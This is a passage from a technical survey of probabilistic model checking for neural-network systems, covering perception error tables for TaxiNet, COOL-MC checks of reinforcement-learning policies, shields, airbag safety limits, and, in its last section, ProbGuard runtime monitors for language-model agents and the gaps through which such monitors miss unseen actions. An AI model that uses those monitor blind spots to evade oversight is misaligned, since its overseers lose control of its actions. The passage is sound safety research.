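PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability that an aircraft starting on the centreline with a straight heading would leave the taxiway within 30 steps. The published results are curves without exact values. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the numbers because the system was at an early stage. They also say that Boeing was retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

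The analysis also used a tool called FACT, which turns the counts in the table into a confidence interval for the final probability. For four steps and confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent, the intervals do not exceed 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and 0.06 for turning too far. With more than four steps, FACT did not finish within two hours.

The intervals leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, the network read none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but at 95 percent confidence the true probability of this error could still be as high as 0.0014. The intervals also cover only the error from having a limited number of images. If the images come mostly from sunny days, a narrow interval may not contain the true probability for a rainy day.

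### Rejecting doubtful images

Discarding images that the network is likely to misread can make the system safer. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from the network that link the activity of certain neurons to errors of more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. One such rule sets eight conditions on seven neurons. If an image meets them all, the system discards it and takes another. After discarding M images in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

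Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1 percent) passed the check. A new confusion matrix, built only from the images that passed, replaces the old one in the model. The check lowered the computed probability of both errors and narrowed the confidence intervals.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that the system would rarely have to hand over control. But their model treats the failures as independent, like the lost probes in the Zeroconf model. With M = 3, this makes the probability of three failures in a row 0.179³, or about 0.6 percent. In the extreme case where one failure always leads to two more, for example because the sun is low, the probability is 17.9 percent.

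### When misreadings come together

Errors in successive images are also assumed to be independent given the aircraft's true state, because the chain draws a fresh estimate from the table in every step. But real images taken moments apart show almost the same scene, so their errors may be correlated.

In the three-position example, suppose half of all runs take place in good light, where the network makes no errors. The other half take place in bad light, where it misreads the centre with probability 0.2 and a side with probability 0.4. The table for all images together is the same as before, but the probability of leaving the taxiway is not:

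| Steps | Independent errors | Same light throughout each run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
| 100 | 0.843 | 0.500 |

The independent model can therefore err in either direction. Over a few steps it underestimates the risk, because an aircraft at the centre leaves the taxiway after two misreadings in a row, and bad light makes such pairs more common. Over 100 steps it overestimates the risk, because it spreads the misreadings over all runs, when half of the runs actually have none.

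A confusion matrix cannot reveal this problem because it does not record the order of the images. Testing for it would require labelled images from complete runs, to compare the error rate after a misreading with the error rate after a correct reading in the same position.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues came close to such a test by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each group, this time for position and heading together, and computed the probability of straying too far from the centreline in two stretches of 20 steps each. In the results below, the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9,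 and otherwise in the worst possible state.

| Light | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Chosen at random in every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to a single table for all images. Together with the original heading table, the two accuracy figures imply that about 43 percent of the images were bright. If the light stayed the same throughout each run and 43 percent of runs were bright, the average probability of an error would be at most 0.43 · 0.030 + 0.57 · 0.551, or about 0.33. The single table's result is therefore fairly accurate as an average over all runs, but it is little more than half the true figure for an aircraft about to taxi in the dark and ten times the true figure for one in bright light.

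Adding light to the model this way restores independence only if the errors have no other shared cause. Within each stretch, the model still draws each step's reading independently, so a dirty lens or worn paint could cause the same problem again.

### Follow-up work: allowing for the worst conditions

Watson and colleagues give a bound on the probability of an error that holds for every order of bright and dark stretches between waypoints, so it can be used when the order is unknown. The bound requires a condition on the aircraft's state at the start of a stretch. From any state that meets the condition, the probability of an error on the next stretch must be at most ε, whether it is bright or dark, and an aircraft that completes the stretch without an error must meet the condition again. The probability of an error in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.01 and k = 20, this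 bound is about 0.18, so a small risk on each stretch can add up over a long route.

Interval models can also cover errors that occur together, if the intervals are wide enough. In the three-position example, suppose the probability of misreading the centre can range from 0 to 0.2 in each step, and that of misreading a side from 0 to 0.4. The worst case over four steps is then 0.205, the value for constant bad light, and this bound holds for every sequence of good and bad light. Confidence intervals computed from all the images together do not cover such errors, because they shrink around the averages of 0.1 and 0.2 as the number of images grows, and so exclude the error probabilities for bad light.

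Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, also widen the intervals, but because the error rate can vary within a zone. Their example is a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. In a synthetic test, the probability of detection falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. A table that treats this range as one zone would give about 0.5 throughout, and more data would not correct this.

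The method first computes a confidence interval for the average in each zone. It then fits a smooth curve to all the data and extends the interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the zone. For a car that started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the resulting bounds contained the simulated probability of stopping safely at every zone width tested. Without the extension, they contained it only when the zones were very narrow. The guarantee holds only if the curve does not underestimate the change within any zone.

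A table can also become wrong when the system moves to a new place. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build an interval model from one environment's data, then use data from another to compute the probability that the new environment's true error rates lie within the old intervals. Suppose the interval for misreading the centre runs from 0.08 to 0.12, and the network misreads 40 of 200 centre images at a new airport. The new rate is almost certainly outside the interval, so the old safety result no longer applies. The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in tests on a waypoint-following task and a simulated car on a hill. Before the system can rely on the result, someone must collect data from the new environment with known true positions.

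Other researchers bound the size of the error instead of estimating its probability in each state. Conformal prediction computes such a bound from held-out data. If 99 past errors and the next one are equally likely to occur in any order, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the next one will be no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. If each of these errors is the largest in a complete run, the guarantee holds however the errors within a run depend on one another. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state, because a single bound has to be large enough for the worst state. This made the safety analysis less pessimistic in two case studies.

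### Choosing a controller that allows for misreadings

The TaxiNet study checks a given controller, but its table comes from earlier work on computing controllers. In DeepDECS, Calinescu and colleagues use probabilistic model checking to find controllers that meet requirements despite the network's errors. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, DeepDECS does not compute confidence intervals. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to changing environments by updating the network during operation, remeasuring the network's uncertainty and computing a new controller with PRISM.

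The controller receives only the estimate, so the search must either treat the problem as a partially observable MDP or compare a limited set of rules that use only the estimate.

The model must also include the disturbances that the controller is meant to correct. In the three-position example, only misreadings move the aircraft away from the centre, so the best controller for an aircraft that starts there would ignore the camera and drive straight ahead. The aircraft would never leave the taxiway. This controller would do badly if the model included wind or uneven ground.

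A computed controller can also depend heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose a robot must cross a corridor that is blocked 20 percent of the time, and its network misreads one image in ten. If the robot crosses after one "clear" reading, it collides with probability 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02. If it waits for two and the errors are independent, the probability is 0.2 · 0.1² = 0.002. With a limit of 0.005, the search would reject the first rule and accept the second. But if glare causes the same misreading in both images, the second rule also leads to a collision with probability 0.02, four times the limit.

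## Reinforcement-learning policies: checking the chain a trained network induces

TaxiNet's inputs are photographs, so its analysis had to replace the network with a table of error rates. Many networks trained by reinforcement learning have simpler inputs, such as a position on a grid or the amount of stock in a warehouse. If the environment is modelled as an MDP, a program can run the network on each state and record the chosen action, so no table of error rates is needed.

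In reinforcement learning, a policy, usually a neural network, acts in a simulated environment and receives a reward after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to collect more reward. The average reward measures training progress but can hide rare failures. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that computes how likely such failures are. The tool connects the model checker Storm to OpenAI Gym, a library of training environments.

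### Building the chain one state at a time

COOL-MC builds the induced chain in four steps:

1. Start with the initial state of the MDP.
2. Run the network on the current state to get an action.
3. Look up that action in the MDP, and add its possible next states with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no new ones appear, then pass the chain to Storm.

The program only needs the network's output, so the method works for any architecture and any number of neurons. It also generates only states that the policy can reach.

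Frozen Lake, a standard training environment, is small enough to follow by hand. An agent has to cross a slippery lake to fetch a frisbee. In the grid below, ~ marks water and F the frisbee:

```
 0     1     2     3
 4     5~    6     7~
 8     9    10    11~
12~   13    14    15F
```

The network picks one of four directions. The agent moves in that direction or in one of the two directions at right angles to it, each with probability 1/3. If a move would leave the grid, the agent stays where it is. Gross and colleagues trained a network for 100,000 rounds of this game. They report its choices in squares 6 and 9, and the rest of the table follows from their results.

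| Square | Network's choice | Next squares, 1/3 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0, 0, 4 |
| 4 | left | 4, 0, 8 |
| 8 | up | 4, 8, 9 |
| 9 | down | 13, 8, 10 |
| 10 | left | 9, 6, 14 |
| 13 | right | 14, 9, 13 |
| 14 | down | 14, 13, 15 (frisbee) |
| 6 | left | 5 (water), 2, 10 |
| 1 | up | 1, 0, 2 |
| 2 | up | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | up | 3, 3, 2 |

The finished chain has 14 of the model's 17 states and 34 of its 152 transitions. The agent can fall into the water only from square 6. From squares 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 it always gets to square 9 eventually, so all of these squares have the same probability x of reaching the frisbee as square 9. The equations are:

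x = ⅓(x₁₃ + x + x₁₀)

x₁₀ = ⅓(x + x₆ + x₁₄)

x₁₃ = ⅓(x₁₄ + x + x₁₃)

x₁₄ = ⅓(x₁₄ + x₁₃ + 1)

x₆ = ⅓(0 + x + x₁₀)

The solution is x = 14/17, or about 0.82, with x₁₀ = 13/17, or about 0.76. The agent therefore falls into the water with probability 3/17, which matches the 0.18 that COOL-MC computed.

These values also show that the 18 percent risk comes from the ice rather than from a fault in the network. In every square, none of the other three directions gives a higher value than the network's choice. Policy iteration would therefore stop at this policy, and no policy reaches the frisbee with a probability above 14/17.

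Building only the chain can also save memory. In another test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The full MDP had 1,077,628 states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain still had a million states, but only 29.3 million transitions, and Storm could check it. The expected time until a collision was 471 steps. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four. On a 12-by-12 grid, with almost three million states, the check failed.

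### Three studies from 2026

Researchers have since applied COOL-MC to medical treatment, bridge maintenance and the supply of blood platelets. All three studies trained networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ran on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Task | States in the full MDP | States in the chain | Result for the network | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
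| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | survival 0.8751 | 0.8751 |
| Three bridges, 20 years | 156,579 | 27,856 | a bridge fails: 0.0355 | 0 |
| Platelet stock, 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | stock runs out: 0.029 | 3.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the bridge study, *COOL-MC* (2026), a network decides each year how much maintenance each of three bridges gets. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and the budget is renewed every four years. The check took 51 seconds and gave a failure probability of 0.0355 under the trained network. The best possible probability is 0, because a neglected bridge loses at most one level per year, which leaves time to repair it. But the reward also favours cheap maintenance, so the gap may come partly from the reward and not only from imperfect training.

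A further test found that the network neglects maintenance towards the end of the 20 years. The researchers changed the network's input so that it always indicated one of the last four years, while the bridges aged as before. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. The network neglects late maintenance because a run ends when a bridge fails or the 20 years are over, and the last step earns no reward in either case. The final decision therefore does not affect the reward, and a failure shortly before the end reduces it very little, even though a real bridge would still have to carry traffic after year 20.

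The study also measured how strongly each input influences the network's output. When bridge 3 was in poor condition and the other two were not, its condition ranked only sixth of the seven inputs. The three bridges play the same role in the model, so there is no good reason to treat them differently. The study suggests retraining with a network whose structure treats all bridges alike.

In the platelet study, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), the network orders blood platelets, which keep for only a few days. Each day is two steps in the model, so 200 steps are 100 days. A PCTL query with the "until" operator showed that in about half of the cases where the stock runs out, it had not previously fallen below five units, so staff watching for low stock would have no warning.

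The figure of 0.029 depends on what the label "empty" means. One transition covers both the day's demand and the next morning's delivery. If demand uses up the stock while an order is on its way, the next state already includes the delivery and does not count as empty. The query therefore misses shortages that last only until the next morning, although the model's cost function penalises them.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses a network that chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The MDP is built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, which are grouped into 716 clinical states. In this model, 87.5 percent of patients survive under the best policy and 63.3 percent under the worst. The trained network matches the best policy, which is unsurprising because it was first trained to copy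 an optimal policy and then saw only optimal actions during further training.

In 93.4 percent of states, the most important input to the network's choice of action is the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, not the patient's condition. Gross suspects that the network has learned to continue or adjust the last dose. This does no harm within the model, since the survival probability is already optimal. It could matter for patients who do not fit any of the 716 states, and the model cannot show how the network would treat them.

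### Random choices, memory and partial observation

Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then choose at random. An early version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action with a probability above 0. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

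P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · δ(s, a)(s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network picks action a in state s. In their example, the network picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, so this transition has probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06.

Always taking a policy's most likely action can give a completely different result from following the policy itself. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The probability of ever being hit is 0 if the player always takes the most likely action, but 1 under the actual policy. Even a small chance of a bad action can raise the probability to 1 if the situation keeps recurring.

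Including all the actions makes the chain larger and slower to build. In the obstacle task, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the build time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. Storm could build and check the entire MDP in two seconds because it did not have to run the network. But that calculation gives the worst case over all policies, which was a collision probability of 1. The trained network's probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84.

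COOL-MC requires a policy without memory. If a network's action depends on earlier observations, the state has to include the network's memory, just as the service robot's state included the automaton. One bit of memory can double the number of states, and storing the last two positions on a grid with 100 squares can multiply it by 10,000. Recurrent networks are harder to check because their memory consists of real numbers that may never return to an earlier value, so the chain may have infinitely many states. Rounding the memory makes it finite, but the result then applies to the rounded network.

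When the network can observe only part of the environment's state, the chain still uses the full states, but the program passes only the observable part to the network. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, so checking it avoids the difficulties of finding an optimal policy under partial observation.

The same idea can show how precise a sensor needs to be. In the bridge study, reducing the ten levels of bridge 1 to three in the network's input only changed the failure probability from 0.03547 to 0.03542. Gross and colleagues also considered a taxi whose fuel gauge cannot distinguish certain levels. They allowed every action the network would choose at any of those levels, which produces an MDP instead of a chain. The MDP's minimum and maximum probabilities bound the result for any way of choosing among these actions.

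### Regions for continuous states

The methods described so far need a finite number of states. But the speed of a car or the angle of a pendulum has infinitely many possible values, and the network may output different probabilities for each. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore group the states into regions and build an interval model to compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps that holds for every starting state.

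The calculation for one region has four parts:

1. Bound the network's output over the whole region. The network uses neurons that either pass on their input or output 0. An optimisation program can represent this with one yes-or-no variable per neuron and find the highest and lowest score of each action.
2. Convert these scores into bounds on the action probabilities.
3. If the bounds are too far apart, split the region and start again with the parts.
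4. For each part and each action, compute a region that contains all possible next states.

The network converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for an action by the sum of e^score over all actions. Suppose that in some region "brake" has a score between 1 and 2, and "accelerate" has a score between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is highest when "brake" has a score of 2 and "accelerate" a score of 0, which gives e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88. It is lowest when the scores are 1 and 0.5, which gives e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5) = 0.62.

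Suppose also that braking keeps the car in this region, and accelerating takes it to a second region, closer to the car ahead. There, the network brakes with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and otherwise causes a crash. The probability of a crash within two steps is then at most 0.38 · 0.5 = 0.19. For some starting states it may be as low as 0.12 · 0.3 = 0.036.

The upper bound is valid because the interval model includes everything the real system can do. With no steps left, the bound holds because a region counts as failed if any of its states is a failure. With more steps left, the true probability of failure is a weighted average of the next states' failure probabilities. The true weights lie within the intervals, and the bound already holds for each next state's region, so the maximum over all permitted weights is at least the true value. There is no matching lower bound, because a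 region counts as failed even if only a small part of it is unsafe.

A 2020 method by the same authors covered policies that always choose the same action in a given state, with randomness coming from actions that sometimes fail. It needed only an ordinary MDP, and its regions were boxes. The 2022 method also allows octagons and more general shapes. To choose where to split a region, it samples the network at 1,000 points and searches for a boundary between different action probabilities.

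Bacci and Parker tested it on three tasks. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, compared with up to four layers of 512 in the 2026 studies.

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small range of starts | 20 | boxes | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large range | 20 | boxes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large range | 20 | octagons | 0 | 33 min |
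| Cruise control, coarse splitting | 7 | boxes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control, fine splitting | 7 | octagons | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Cruise control, fine splitting, no merging | 7 | octagons | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.057 | 71 min |

The bound depends heavily on the shape of the regions, so a high bound may reflect the regions and not the policy. For the ball, boxes gave a bound of 0.63 because large boxes overlapped with the unsafe states, even though the policy never fails within 20 steps. For cruise control, three calculations for the same task gave bounds from 0.031 to 0.62. Merging, in which the program reuses an earlier region if it contains the new one, saves time but loosens the bound.

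The number of steps is the more serious limit. Most of the step counts in the table are the largest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. In the cruise-control task, the car ahead drives at 28 metres per second, and the controlled car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 metres per second. The controlled car can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second. If it starts at 32, then even at full braking it gains 4²/2 = 8 metres on the car ahead before their speeds match, so with a starting gap of 3 metres every policy eventually leads to a collision. A low bound on the probability of a crash within seven steps does not rule out that a crash is inevitable soon afterwards.

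### Distilling a policy into a smaller model

Another way to deal with a large or continuous environment is to learn a small MDP from runs of the trained policy and check that instead. Florent Delgrange and colleagues developed such a method, called distillation, which bounds the difference between the small model and the original.

The bound follows from a short argument about discounted values. Suppose each original state has a representative in the small model. The rewards of the two differ by at most e, and the probability of any set of next states differs by at most d. All values lie between 0 and V, and the discount factor is γ. Let D be the largest difference between the value of a state and that of its representative. After one step, the error consists of at most e from the reward, γdV from the different probabilities, and γD from the remaining steps, so

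D ≤ e + γ(dV + D), which gives D ≤ (e + γdV) / (1 − γ)

For a discounted probability of failure, V is 1, and e is 0 if the labels match. With γ = 0.99 and a per-step error of d = 0.001, the bound is 0.099, or almost ten percentage points. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the formula gives no bound.

Checking d in every state of a large environment is infeasible, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate the average errors over the states the policy visits. These averages can be bounded from samples with a PAC guarantee. The guarantee is therefore weakest for states the policy rarely visits, where an unusual failure may well begin.

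### Shields

Checking a finished policy can reveal a high risk but does not reduce it. A shield is a separate component that blocks actions whose computed risk is too high, during training or in operation. In the usual arrangement, which Gross describes, the network proposes an action and the shield replaces it only if it is not permitted in the current state.

To find that set, a model checker computes the risk of each action on the assumption that the safest possible actions follow. On the frozen lake, the probabilities of falling into the water within three steps are:

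| Square | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.667 | 0.704 |

A fixed limit of 0.1 works in square 9, where it permits only "down", but in square 6 it would block all four directions. In 2020, Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and others proposed a relative rule, which they tested on the video game Pac-Man. The rule blocks an action if the action's risk, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, is higher than the risk of the safest action, so it always permits the safest action. With a factor of 0.8, the limit in square 9 is 0.037/0.8 = 0.046, which again permits only "down". In square 6 the limit is 0.46, which permits "left" and "right".

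The number of steps the shield looks ahead also matters. Without a limit, the safest action in square 0 is "up", which has a risk of 0 because an agent that always moves up stays in the top row and never falls in. The other three actions have a risk of about 0.012, so the relative rule blocks them and the agent never fetches the frisbee. With a limit of three steps, all four actions have a risk of 0, and the agent can set off.

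### What blocking each step guarantees over a whole run

Even a strict limit on each action may allow a high risk over a whole run. Suppose a robot can drive fast, with a 1 percent chance of a crash in each step, or slowly, with none. The computed risk of driving fast once is 1 percent, because the calculation assumes that the robot drives slowly from then on. A shield with a limit of 5 percent therefore permits driving fast at every step. After 100 fast steps, the probability that the robot has crashed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

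To limit the risk of the whole run to 0.05, the shield must track the risk already taken. In this example, it can permit five fast steps, which give a total risk of 0.049, and must block the sixth. The number of fast steps taken becomes part of the state, so the shielded system needs memory. One can instead compute the whole policy with the limit as a constraint, as in the multi-objective methods for service robots, but this leaves the learner less freedom.

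The problem disappears if the shield permits only actions with no risk. Every such action leads to states from which the agent can still avoid failure with certainty, so another permitted action is always available, and the guarantee holds for the whole run. Many environments have no such actions. On the frozen lake, the agent has them in the top row but not in square 9.

Gross's sepsis network trained with a different kind of shield, which replaced every action that did not maximise the probability of survival with a randomly chosen one that did. This requires solving the full MDP in advance, which is feasible for 717 states but not for the large environments where reinforcement learning is most useful.

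### When there is no faithful model of the environment

All these methods need a model of the environment, and for most real systems nobody has an accurate one. A model of a simulated game can be exact. But the bridge study's transition probabilities and rewards are partly invented, so its figure of 0.0355 is not an estimate for any real bridge.

*COOL-MC*, the bridge study, argues that a rough model is still useful for finding faults, because the neglect near the end of the 20 years and the bias towards bridge 1 are properties of the network and may well appear in other environments. This is a good argument for faults that the check finds, since engineers can try to reproduce them in a more detailed simulator. It is much weaker when the check finds nothing, since the rough model may leave out the situation in which the network fails.

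A model can also be built from data, as in the sepsis study. Its records date from 2001 to 2012 and reflect how doctors treated patients then. Gross warns that treatment standards have since changed and that grouping patients into 716 states loses clinical detail. The benchmark's creators say it should not guide medical practice.

For models built from data, Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention uncertain Markov models, such as interval models. These account for errors in the probabilities, but not for a missing state or an unrecorded cause.

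A different objection applies when the model is good. If a model checker can solve the full MDP, it can compute an optimal policy directly, so there seems to be little reason to train a network. In all three studies from 2026, Storm could solve the full MDP, and in two of them the optimal policy was much safer than the network. Gross replies that a network can also act in states outside the model, and that larger MDPs are too big to solve. The second point holds only if the network visits a small part of the MDP or leaves out enough transitions. The chain had 0.3 percent of the MDP's states for the platelets but 93 percent for the two obstacles on the 10-by-10 grid, and there the method soon reached its own limit.

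## Language-model agents and the claim that a failure is rare

An airbag that fires during normal driving can make the driver lose control of the car. Manufacturers therefore have to argue that accidental firing almost never happens, and safety standards limit how often it may happen. A safety integrity level is a limit on the probability or rate of a dangerous failure. In *Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA*, Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues give limits for accidental firing of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the airbags of the time and 10⁻⁸ per hour for new ones under the then-draft ISO 26262 standard for road vehicles.

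*Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) traces this way of thinking to IEC 61508, a general standard from the late 1990s. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong. Under the standard, they were instead to quantify the risk and reduce it until it was acceptable.

### From component failures to a system failure

Aljazzar and colleagues built a PRISM model of an airbag system with the car-parts supplier TRW. Two acceleration sensors feed one or two microcontrollers, which decide whether the car is crashing. The airbag can fire only if one electronic switch supplies power and a second circuit triggers the igniter. Each part and each connecting line has its own module and failure rate. A failed part behaves differently. For example, a faulty microcontroller may command the airbag to fire when there is no crash. The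 model is a continuous-time Markov chain with up to 615,600 states.

With one microcontroller, the probability of accidental firing on five- and ten-hour drives was slightly above the stricter limit when the model included failures of the microcontroller and the power supply. With two microcontrollers, the system met the limit in every case listed.

The researchers also computed a counterexample, a set of runs whose total probability exceeds the limit, for the design with one microcontroller. The trigger circuit was the least reliable part, but runs with a failed microcontroller contributed most of the probability. A second microcontroller therefore helps more than a better trigger circuit. TRW kept the real failure rates confidential, so readers cannot repeat the calculation.

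### Why testing alone is not enough

Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing. If its failure rate were p per hour, the probability of running that long without a failure would be about e^(−pn), which falls below 5 percent once pn exceeds 3. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Establishing a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion hours. A million cars driven for 300 hours each could supply the 300 million hours, but only after the airbags were in use.

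Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes the same point about software. If a program fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years. Extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate as programmers fix bugs does not help much. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

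How much redundancy reduces the risk of failure depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 3 · 10⁻¹² per input, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one input per second. Without independence, the figure could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

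Testing can show that versions do not fail independently, but it cannot confirm independence when joint failures are this rare. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures should occur at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred years of testing would probably still show no joint failures.

The airbag calculation has a better foundation because it starts from the failure rates of physical parts, which are much easier to measure than the whole system's failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that electrically isolated hardware fails independently, although no test can prove it. They do not extend this assumption to design errors. Two microcontrollers with the same programming error could fail at the same moment.

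### Learning a chain from an agent's logs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a tool or moving an object, and reads the result. It has no list of parts with known failure rates. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead estimate a Markov chain from records of the agent's behaviour:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions about the situation. For a household robot, they might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.
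2. A program answers these questions at every step of the recorded runs. Each combination of answers is one state.
3. The program estimates the transition probabilities from counts with Laplace smoothing, adding 1 for every transition that the expert considers possible.
4. PRISM computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, starting from each state.

While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability for the current state. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

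In a small invented example, a robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It turns the stove off with probability 0.7 or leaves the room with the stove still on with probability 0.3. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays away too long, which causes an accident. If u is the probability of an accident from the kitchen and v the probability from outside, then u = 0.3v and v = 0.2 + 0.8u, which gives u ≈ 0.079 and v ≈ 0.263. The probability of staying safe is about 0.921 in the kitchen and 0.737 outside, so the monitor acts whenever the robot leaves if its threshold is 0.9, but never acts before an accident if its threshold is 0.7.

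### What the monitor achieved

Wang and Wei tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
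| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent lowered the share of unsafe runs by 38 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by 49. Much of the safety gain therefore came from preventing the agent from doing anything. Warnings lowered the share of unsafe runs by 27 points and the share of completed tasks by only 12, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

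Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs, and its average warning time before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest average warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

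These results show that a rough model can be useful as an alarm, but they do not support a claim that failures are rare. Wang and Wei calculate that guaranteeing the household chains are accurate to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per chain. A weaker guarantee, covering only the property that the monitor checks, would take between 185 and 1,016. Even an error of 0.1 would be far too large for checking a claim that a failure happens once in a thousand runs.

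### Do the states contain enough information?

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a tool that tests this assumption before using the chain. It sorts an agent's steps into groups such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", estimates the transitions between them, and adds final states for success and failure.

The tool then makes two checks. The first compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps until success. The second tests whether the last two states predict the next one better than the current state alone, after a penalty for the extra parameters. In 15 sets of artificial runs where the next state did depend on the last two, the first check found no problem in any set, but the second rejected the chain in every set. A chain can therefore predict completion times well even though its states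 leave out relevant history.

In a controlled simulation, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053 on held-out runs for seven agent designs. Tests on recorded runs from the agent benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench remain future work.

A chain can pass both checks and still give a monitor the wrong probability for a particular run. In the stove example, suppose that half the time the robot leaves to fetch a package and always returns in time. The other half of the time, it leaves to carry groceries and stays away too long with probability 0.4. If the reason is drawn independently each time, the recorded states follow exactly the chain above, so the chain passes both checks. Yet when the robot has just left the kitchen, the true probability of staying safe is 0.92 if it is fetching a package and 0.55 if it is carrying groceries. The monitor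 reports 0.74 in both cases, which is correct only as an average over the two.

### Behaviour outside the log

Rare failures may not appear in the log. Suppose the agent visited a state 30 times, four next states are possible, and it never entered the unsafe one. The observed frequency of the unsafe transition is 0, but adding 1 to each count gives an estimated probability of 1/34, or about 0.03. The true probability could be one in a million or one in twenty, and 30 visits are too few to distinguish these. The estimate for a rare event therefore depends mostly on the rule for handling transitions that were never observed.

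An entirely new action is harder to notice. If the robot turns on an oven for the first time, the three questions about the stove and the kitchen have the same answers as before, so the monitor assigns the robot to an existing state and reports that state's risk. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors from an inadequate set of states.

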